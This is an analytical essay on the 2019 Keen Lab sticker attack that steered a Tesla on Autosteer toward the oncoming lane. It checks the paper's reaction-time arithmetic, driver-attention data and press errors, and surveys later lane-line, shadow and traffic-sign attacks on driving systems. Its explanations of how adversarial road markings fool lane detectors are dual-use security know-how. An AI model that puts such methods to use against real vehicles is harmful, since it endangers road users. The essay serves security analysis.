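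The 2017 update cannot have blocked every way of breaking into the car's software, because Tencent Keen Security Lab still gained root privilege on software from early 2018. The second update was presumably release 2018.24, which blocked the method the lab had used, but that fix did nothing about the stickers.

Tesla gave much the same reply when Jing and colleagues sent it their attack method and videos, again relying on the driver to prevent an accident. According to their summary of the reply, the company confirmed the effect on the car, stressed that the driver should still pay full attention, and did not mention any plan to fix the problem. It may have been working on a fix without announcing it.

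### The 0.918-second claim

Jing and colleagues write that a driver could not react in time to the 5.1-metre deviation in their crossroads run, which takes 0.918 seconds at about 40 km/h. They compare that time with reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events.

The researchers do not show how they calculated 0.918 seconds, but the number is easy to reproduce. A speed of 40 km/h is 11.1 metres per second, half of that is 5.56, and 5.1 / 5.56 = 0.918. A car travelling at 30 degrees to the road moves sideways at half its speed, so the researchers seem to have assumed that the car was already heading 30 degrees to the left when the swerve began.

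A car on a straight course has no sideways speed at first and has to build it up. If its sideways acceleration is constant, then

distance = ½ × acceleration × time²

To move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, the car would have to accelerate sideways at 2 × 5.1 / 0.918² = 12.1 m/s². This is about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver, and a driver-assistance system would be very unlikely to steer that sharply. The car would also end up moving sideways at 11.1 metres per second, its entire speed, so it would be driving straight across the road instead of along the oncoming lane.

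A more plausible assumption is a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², which is a firm turn. The car would then need about 1.8 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, twice the paper's figure. The whole manoeuvre would take longer, because the car would still be heading about 30 degrees to the left at that point. In the experiment, the car ended up driving along the oncoming lane, so it must also have steered back to the right. If it turned left for half the sideways distance and right equally hard for the other half, it would need 2.6 seconds.

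The start of the swerve is much quicker. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres to spare on either side. At 3 m/s², its left side reaches the edge of the lane after about 0.7 seconds, well before the driver in the paper's comparison has reacted. Gentler steering gives the driver more time:

| Sideways acceleration | First 0.75 metres | 5.1 metres, still heading left | 5.1 metres, straightened out |
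|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.2 s | 3.2 s | 4.5 s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.9 s | 2.3 s | 3.2 s |
| 3 m/s² | 0.7 s | 1.8 s | 2.6 s |

These times are approximate and a little too short, because they leave out the time the steering takes to turn. The paper doesn't report the car's sideways acceleration or the time between the four moments it illustrates, so it is unclear which row is closest to the actual drive.

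The 0.918-second figure is therefore almost certainly wrong, but part of the argument still holds. At 3 m/s², a driver who takes 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react would do so before the car has moved the full 5.1 metres, but too late to keep it in its lane. At 1 m/s², the same driver would react about when the car reaches the edge of the lane.

The reaction times are also uncertain. They come from an article published in 2000 about how long drivers take to brake. Hardly any cars could steer themselves then, so the times presumably describe people who were already in control. Someone supervising Autosteer may first have to put their hands on the wheel and work out what the car is doing. But a driver whose hands are already on the wheel, as the manual requires, would feel it turn and might react sooner than one who has to see the car drift.

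### What an override could achieve

After reacting, the driver still needs time to stop the car's sideways drift. Suppose the car swerves at 3 m/s² and the driver steers back at 6 m/s². When the driver reacts, the car is 2.2 to 2.7 metres off course and drifting left at about 4 metres per second. Stopping the drift takes another 0.6 or 0.7 seconds, by which time the car is 3.2 to 4.1 metres off course. With 3.5-metre lanes, that is close to the middle of the oncoming lane. If the car had swerved at only 1 m/s², the same correction would limit the deviation to about a metre, and the car would stray less than half a metre over the edge of its lane.

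Braking would make a collision less severe, but it would not bring the car back to its lane. At 40 km/h the car travels 13 to 15 metres before the driver reacts. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would then stop it in about another 9 metres. If the intersection is 20 metres across, as in the earlier example, the car would stop just past it, at the start of the oncoming lane.

Whether a driver could intervene in time depends on the traffic. On an empty road, a driver could spend a few seconds in the wrong lane and steer back without harm. If the Tesla and an oncoming car are each travelling at 40 km/h, the gap between them closes by 22 metres every second. A driver who reacts normally might then be unable to avoid a crash, even though Tesla is right that the controls work at any time.

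Autosteer is physically easy to override, perhaps too easy. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have switched it off accidentally by turning the wheel hard enough, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds later. The cruise control would also stay on if a driver corrected a swerve with the steering wheel alone, so the car would keep holding its speed.

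NHTSA tested Level 2 systems from several makers and found that only Autopilot resisted the driver's attempts to adjust the steering and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems paused lane centring and resumed it by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. In the sticker attack, the cut-off has an advantage, because a driver who happened to be gripping the wheel firmly might stop the swerve without having to react. But a grip that firm could also switch Autosteer off in ordinary bends, so most users have good reason to hold the wheel loosely.

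### Would the car have warned the driver?

A warning could give the driver more time, but the stickers are unlikely to trigger one. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) explain in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* that Autopilot prompts the driver to take over when it can no longer track the lane markings with confidence. If the software detected the stickers with as much confidence as it had detected the squares in the digital test, this condition for a warning was not met.

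That leaves the periodic reminder to touch the steering wheel, which works on a much longer timescale. According to the Tesla documentation that the two Duke University researchers cite, a driver can go up to 60 seconds without hands on the wheel at 25 mph (40 km/h), falling steadily to 10 seconds at 90 mph. At 40 km/h, about the speed of the crossroads run, a car covers two-thirds of a kilometre in 60 seconds. A driver who ignores the first reminder gets the final alert about 15 seconds later. The documentation describes newer cars than Keen Lab's, but any timer of this kind would be unlikely to go off during a swerve of two or three seconds.

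Bauchwitz and Cummings also measured the interval in three Model 3 cars in March 2020. On a highway at 70 mph, the driver took his hands off the wheel, waited for an alert, responded and let go again. The average wait was just over 30 seconds in all three cars, longer than the 25 seconds that the documentation implies.

Their lane-shift test is closer to the sticker scenario. On a closed track, the cars drove at 25 mph towards a painted yellow line that shifted the right-hand lane to the left. Traffic cones blocked the old lane, but its original white lines were still visible. Two of the three cars avoided the cones in every run, while the third headed for them in all ten of its runs and the driver had to steer away. The cars gave no alert in 14 of the 30 runs, including seven of the third car's ten.

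The difference was unexpected because all three cars were the same model, and the researchers could not fully explain it. A test of three cars on one staged layout is too small to estimate how often Teslas would fail to warn their drivers, but it shows that a driver could not count on an alert before the car took the wrong path, even where the markings were obviously confusing.

### How attentive drivers are

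All this assumes that the driver is watching the road. Jing and colleagues concede that a driver who knows about the attack and pays full attention to the ground may notice the markings in advance, but they argue that drivers are likely to pay less attention with Autosteer on. The statistics they cite are about distracted driving and phone use in general, so these do not support the claim about Autosteer.

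Better evidence comes from an investigation of Autopilot that the US regulator, NHTSA, closed in April 2024. The agency reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. A head-on collision in an oncoming lane would be this type of crash.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact:

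| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Most of these drivers crashed even though they had more time to react than the swerve in the crossroads run would probably have allowed. NHTSA also found that in 82% of the 135 incidents for which it had data on drivers' responses, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In 78%, the driver did not steer or steered that late. The drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, so satisfying the car's checks did not mean they were ready to take over.

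These percentages cover only crashes, so they leave out Autopilot drivers who noticed a hazard early and steered round it. The investigation shows that inattentive drivers often failed to use several seconds of warning, but it cannot show how many drivers were inattentive at any given moment.

NHTSA noted that when a hazard was visible for less than two seconds, prompt action could make the crash less severe even if it was too late to prevent it. This partly supports Tesla's argument, since an attentive driver who brakes in the middle of the intersection is better off than one who does nothing, but it doesn't show that the attack is no concern.

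Some research suggests that Autopilot users do stay alert. Musk quoted one such study in Autopilot's favour, but The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* criticises him for omitting the researchers' warnings against sweeping conclusions about Autopilot's overall safety.

High average attention among drivers would also be less reassuring against stickers, because an attacker can leave them in place until a distracted driver passes. If, hypothetically, 95% of drivers are watching the road at any moment, then about five of every 100 Teslas crossing the intersection on Autosteer will have a driver who is not. The attack might not work on every car.

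In 2019, Tesla answered the lab by saying that drivers should be prepared to intervene, but it later conceded that its cars might not do enough to keep them prepared. In December 2023, it filed a recall covering every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla stated in the filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, and proposed more effective warnings as a remedy. The agency concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how much Autopilot allowed them to do.

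The Washington Times (2024) reported that when the agency closed the investigation, it announced another into the effect of the recall. Concern about inattentive Tesla drivers has continued. In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress urged the agency to act on the misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

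Ford has had the same problem. After investigating two crashes involving partially automated Fords, the NTSB found that Ford's driver monitoring did not effectively counter distraction when drivers looked away from the road. Even a system that reliably detected such glances would need a moment to sound an alert, and the driver would need another to look up and understand the scene. When a car swerves out of its lane in about a second, monitoring helps mainly if it has already kept the driver's eyes on the road.

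## How the press and researchers judged the demonstration

Most people heard about the stickers from news articles in the days after Keen Lab's announcement on 29 March 2019. The articles generally got the main event right, but many got details wrong, including some that affect how serious the result seems. Later, researchers who cited the work questioned whether an intersection was a fair place to test a system meant for roads with lane lines.

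### The news coverage compared with the lab's report

Bloomberg (2019) gave one of the more reliable accounts. It listed the wipers, the gamepad steering and the road markings as separate findings, quoted the lab's sentence about the stickers, and made clear that Tesla claimed a fix only for the steering. MIT Technology Review also distinguished the steering hijack from the stickers, but it wrote that the car went "careening" into the oncoming lane, although the lab never described the turn as violent.

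Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* quoted both the lab and Tesla at length. It correctly explained that the lab had misled the car's cameras instead of hacking its software, but it left out the gamepad, the one finding that needed a hacked car. Boing Boing (2019) covered both the stickers and the gamepad and distinguished between them. But it immediately went on to discuss an "attack chain" that Tesla said it had patched, so a reader could easily have assumed the patches stopped the stickers too.

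The most common mistake was reporting that there were three stickers on the road. The lab gave that number only for the squares in its digital picture. Copying probably helped the mistake spread. Packet Storm reposted an Ars Technica story with this number, and Sophos News' *Researchers trick Tesla’s Autopilot into driving into oncoming traffic* repeated it in almost the same words. Both articles say the algorithms detected "a line that indicated the lane was shifting to the left", so they are not independent evidence for the number. Both also describe the stickers as nearly invisible to drivers, which is a stronger claim than the lab's "inconspicuous", and the lab reported no test with drivers.

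| Claim | Article | The lab's account |
|---|---|---|
| Three stickers lay on the road | Packet Storm, Sophos News, CyberScoop, Leftlane News | "Some small stickers", with no number |
| The stickers lay over road markings | CyberScoop | They lay on the ground in an intersection |
| The stickers lay in the middle of a lane | Leftlane News | They lay on the ground in an intersection |
| The stickers were red | Dellinger | No colour given; red marks their position in a diagram and a photograph |
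| A firmware flaw let outsiders push the car into the wrong lane | CyberScoop | The lane tests needed no break-in |
| Keen Lab altered a picture of a panda | Sophos News | The panda comes from Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Tesla's patches had addressed the problems | Dellinger | The only fixes it mentions are for the break-in |

The danger depends heavily on where the stickers are placed and little on their number or colour. The lab put them at an intersection, where the car had no painted line beside it. If the lab had put them over existing markings, as CyberScoop reported, the test would have shown that a few stickers could make the car disregard painted lines.

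Leftlane News gave an even more alarming account, in which three stickers in the middle of an ordinary lane made the car leave it. The lab reported no such test. A car that did this could do so almost anywhere, including on the highways where Tesla wanted drivers to use Autosteer.

Dellinger also wrote that the attack worked in daylight and did not need rain or snow to confuse the car. This seems to be a misreading. The lab mentioned rain, snow and strong light as conditions in which lane recognition was robust, and it did not report the weather during the drive with the stickers.

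Sophos News covered the wider context better. It separated the break-in from the sticker test and reminded readers that Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, despite its name. It also pointed out that the car followed the fake path without asking the driver's permission, although Autopilot was supposed to do so before changing lanes. This is true, but the rule could hardly have helped because, according to the lab, the car mistook the stickers for the edge of its own lane. The software therefore detected no lane change for the driver to approve.

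### A bug or a booby trap?

FreightWaves, a news site for the freight industry, opened its story by reporting that, according to "experts", the hack highlighted safety concerns about self-driving vehicles but fell outside the "accepted scope" of attacks on them. The only expert it named was Enrique Dans, the business school professor who compared the altered road to a booby trap, and none of his quoted remarks mentions an accepted scope. He may have written more in his email than the article printed. The article is evidence of only one person's opinion, but Packet Storm described a similar view at the time, so he was probably not alone in holding it.

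Dans argued that the stickers exposed neither a software bug nor a hardware limitation, because somebody had deliberately modified the road. He added that it would be "extremely difficult to set a proper limit for this type of intervention".

The point about limits is the better of the two. Anyone who wants to cause a crash can pour oil on a bend, drop a stone from a bridge or turn a road sign round, and nobody expects a carmaker to protect its customers from all of this. If vulnerability to a few stickers counts as a defect in the car, vulnerability to these other hazards might count as one too.

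The stickers could be a booby trap and still reveal a defect in Autopilot, because a trap works only if its target has a weakness. Many security flaws cause no trouble until somebody deliberately exploits them. When Keen Lab broke into the Autopilot computer, it also deliberately fed the car data that Tesla had never meant it to receive, and Tesla treated that as a flaw and fixed it.

One possible limit is whether the same trick would work on a competent human driver. Oil makes a car skid whoever is driving, but a few small stickers would probably mislead very few people. This test is rough, because people also make mistakes that software does not, but it at least distinguishes the stickers from the oil.

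Despite his comparison, Dans found the results interesting and thought they might merit some action by Tesla to improve the car's behaviour in certain circumstances. FreightWaves wrote that he had echoed Tesla's assessment, but Tesla's statement included no such concession.

Tencent Keen Security Lab called the lane problem a "potential high-risk design weakness" and hoped that manufacturers would pay attention to the "potential product defects" its tests exposed. It stressed that an attacker could interfere with a car, and to some extent control it, without any physical or remote connection. "Control" is a strong word for making a car turn one way at one prepared spot, though the lab did qualify it.

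The lab's best answer to Dans is its criticism that the car could not recognise an oncoming lane, because that weakness exists no matter who marked the road. Leftover roadworks paint in the wrong place could mislead the car too, and Dans's argument does not cover that case because nobody would have put the paint there to fool the car.

FreightWaves presented the lab's side misleadingly. It wrote that the Tencent team "stands by its conclusions" and quoted two passages from the end of the lab's report. The lab had written both passages before Tesla and Dans commented, so neither was a response to their comments.

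### Had the lab shown it in real driving?

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked in the car security unit of the supplier Harman, wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet demonstrated the fake lane "in real driving conditions". The lab's report and video show a road test, so this is true only if "real driving conditions" is read narrowly.

The paper uses the phrase "real-world driving conditions" broadly enough to cover its own test of altered speed-limit signs, which took place on a track in the Negev desert. If that counts as real driving, Keen Lab's drive should count too, even if the lab had closed the road.

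The Harman experiment was also better because the team counted how often each sign worked under varied conditions. They drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, changed the car's position in the lane, and continued for several hours as the light changed, recording the system's output from the car's internal network. Keen Lab published nothing comparable for the stickers.

Even the Harman result, in which about 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, applies only to the most promising signs. The team had designed about 1,500, displayed them on a television in front of a camera, and tested the pictures on a second sign classifier. About 100 did well enough to go forward, and the team printed a selection of those.

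Morgulis and colleagues may have underrated the lab's work more generally. They describe their experiment as the first in which an adversarial object fooled a commercial classification system in the real world. But Keen Lab had already used a picture on a screen to set off a real Tesla's wipers, through a network the lab calls a "rain classifier". Morgulis and colleagues mention this test but do not explain why it doesn't count as an earlier example.

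### Drawn lines and dirty patches

Two years later, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, by Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, compared drawn lines with large road patches carrying an optimised dirt pattern. Sato and Chen judged the drawn lines easier to deploy but less effective, "based on our experience". They cited the 2021 paper by Jing and colleagues for the drawn lines, not the lab's 2019 report.

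Their measurements are more mixed than this verdict. The table gives the share of 40 simulated highway scenarios in which each attack pushed the car far enough towards the intended side. An attacker with full access can see the detector's internal numbers, while an attacker without that access can only submit pictures and observe the results.

| Lane detector | Drawn line, no inside access | Dirty patch, full access | Dirty patch, no inside access |
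|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 90% | 78% | 53% |
| UltraFast | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| SCNN | 58% | 78% | 43% |
| PolyLaneNet | 30% | 48% | 25% |

Drawn lines did better than the full-access patches on two detectors and worse on the other two. They beat the patches designed without inside access on all four. Some of the differences are small. For example, 83% and 75% differ by only three scenarios out of 40. Sato and Chen suspect that their search method struggled to design good patches without inside access because it had to keep them looking like ordinary dirt. A better method might produce patches that work as well as the drawn lines.

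The full-access patches perform best on three of the four detectors if pushing the car to either side counts as a success. But an attacker who wants to send a car into oncoming traffic has to choose the side, so the figures in the table are more relevant to Keen Lab's scenario.

Another result supports the view that drawn lines are easy to use. Sato and Chen tested lines designed for one detector on the others. Lines designed for LaneATT pushed the car off course, to one side or the other, in 90% of the scenarios when PolyLaneNet was detecting the lanes. Lines designed for PolyLaneNet itself did so in only 48%. If commercial systems behaved the same way, an attacker could design a line on free software without first breaking into a Tesla. The paper did not test this on a commercial car.

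Others considered the method much less practical. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* rates Jing and colleagues' approach as impractical because the attacker has to extract images from inside Autopilot and repeat the search for each site. It also objects that marking a public road is illegal. *Dirty Road Can Attack*, by Sato and colleagues, also raises the legal problem and adds that the attacker has to work in the middle of the road. Its solution is to print a dirt pattern on an adhesive road patch, which people posing as road workers could lay at night.

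These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because finding a good position for the stickers is much harder than sticking them down. The law would not deter somebody who wanted to cause a crash, but that person would be more likely to be noticed while kneeling in an intersection to apply the stickers.

### Was an intersection a fair place to test Autosteer?

*Dirty Road Can Attack* makes the main research objection to the lab's test. Tencent had fooled Autopilot with white stickers on a part of the road without lane lines, but lane-centring systems are designed for roads that have them. The paper therefore argues that the lab had not attacked Autopilot within its intended operating conditions. It also criticises the lab for not designing the stickers systematically.

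Tesla defined those conditions by the type of road. The 2018 owner's manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, and ruled out construction zones and places where cyclists or pedestrians might be present. The condition in *Dirty Road Can Attack* depends on the lane paint instead. A road can therefore meet one condition without meeting the other, as with a city street that has fresh lines or a highway where the lines have worn away.

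Keen Lab's intersection almost certainly fails both, so the objection is correct as far as well-marked highways are concerned.

It is much less informative about the risk on other roads, because Tesla let drivers use Autosteer there. In May 2017, Electrek (2017) reported that an update had raised Autosteer's maximum speed off the highway for cars with second-generation Autopilot hardware. The maximum had been 35 mph. After the update, it was 5 mph above the speed limit, or 45 mph if the car had not detected a limit. Electrek wrote that this made Autosteer usable on undivided roads, and that Autosteer performed solidly even on some with few or no markings.

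A separate speed limit for ordinary roads makes little sense unless Tesla expected people to use Autosteer on them. The company kept this approach. In a later Model S manual, Tesla explains that if a driver uses Autosteer on a residential road or a road without a centre divider, the car may limit its speed and display a message, but it will still steer.

US crash investigators had criticised Autopilot before Keen Lab ran its test. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Axios' *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (2017), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Autopilot had worked as designed but had allowed the car to operate outside the environment it was intended for. The crash happened on a four-lane road without limited access. The NTSB's crash report listed the intended operating conditions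 of Level 2 systems as a separate safety issue.

The board then recommended that Tesla limit where Autopilot could operate. Four years later, in October 2021, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had not responded to the recommendations, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

Tesla could have raised the objection itself when it replied to Keen Lab, but it argued instead that the driver could override the car and that the researchers had altered the road. It possibly left the objection out because it would have raised the awkward question of why the car kept steering through an intersection if Tesla had not designed Autosteer for intersections.

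*Dirty Road Can Attack* would not fully satisfy Tesla's definition either. It sets a success criterion for local roads as well as highways, and one of its simulated cars hits an oncoming truck. Including local roads is reasonable in a paper about where people really use these systems, but by the same reasoning, so is Keen Lab's use of an intersection.

The demonstration at the intersection left open whether a false line can mislead a car when real lane lines are visible. In simulations by Sato and Chen, false lines drawn on highways with visible lane lines often sent the car off course. This suggests that clear lane lines do not always protect a car, though the simulations cannot show how well they would have protected a Model S.

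### Later tests on real roads and cars

Few groups have since tested false lane lines on real vehicles. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues published the closest result to Keen Lab's. According to Sato and Chen, Nassi's team misled a Tesla at night by projecting false lane lines onto the road from a drone.

A separate group found that a Tesla would follow a false lane line made of light, which partly makes up for the lack of an independent replication. But light on a dark road may look quite different to a camera from stickers in daylight. The result supports the general claim that false lines can mislead the car, but not that a few small stickers are enough.

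The researchers behind the shadow attack then ran a full-size test with a 2022 Honda Civic steered by a Comma 3X, the add-on device that runs OpenPilot. They marked a 20-metre lane on a mock road and mounted a canopy on a nearby building at a height of 2.95 metres. Sunlight through two long slots in the canopy cast two bright stripes on the ground, each about 14 centimetres wide and 18.5 metres long. The stripes ran at an angle of about 6 degrees to the lane.

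The device first recognised the real lines. It then identified one stripe as a lane line, and soon afterwards the other, and steered the car between them into cardboard barriers. The set-up cost less than $250.

The lane was unusually narrow, though. It was 1.6 metres wide, which is less than the width of a Civic, so the car might not leave a lane of normal width as readily. The paper does not give a success rate for the full-size test. It also tested a version that leads into an oncoming lane, but only in simulation and on a miniature road. On the miniature road, a magnet moved the device along, so the test showed what the device detected but not how a car would have steered.

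In the simulations, a single false stripe was never enough to cause a crash. OpenPilot accepted it as a lane line, but as the car drove on, the software went back to relying on the real line or the kerb. The researchers had to add a second, parallel stripe so that the two looked like a complete lane. Keen Lab's attack worked with one row of stickers. Although OpenPilot and Autopilot are different systems, these results are consistent with the missing lines at Keen Lab's intersection having made the attack easier.

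The paper also evaluates a defence that tracks lane lines over time and rejects those that don't fit earlier detections. It stopped 58.5% to 68% of the false lines. If Autopilot used its lane history this way, it might still have accepted many false lines.

The broadest test of commercial cars concerns road signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks that make a sign undetectable on four car models from leading brands, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The overall success rate was 6.67%, exactly two in 30, so the attacks in the other two combinations presumably worked every time. The average success rate in the original papers, which mostly used academic software, was 51.6%.

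This is a good reason not to generalise from one car. Keen Lab tested one model with one version of the software, and stickers that fooled it might do nothing to a car from another maker. The low rate is weaker evidence about the lab's result on its own car, because Keen Lab worked with the network it wanted to fool, while Wang and colleagues designed their attacks on publicly available software and hoped they would carry over to cars whose software they could not inspect.

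They also found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. This makes a real sign very hard to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has 20 independent chances to recognise a sign, and that an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it each time. The attack must work all 20 times to succeed, which has a probability of 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. The memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign. If the system has only a 10% chance of accepting the fake each time, the probability that it accepts it at least once is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%.

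Keen Lab also found it harder to hide a real line than to create a false one, but not for the same reason. A fake speed limit may need to fool the camera only once, but a lane line guides the steering continuously, so a fake one has to keep fooling the camera until the car has left its lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* calculates that fooling a lane-centring system for a single camera frame would move a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.
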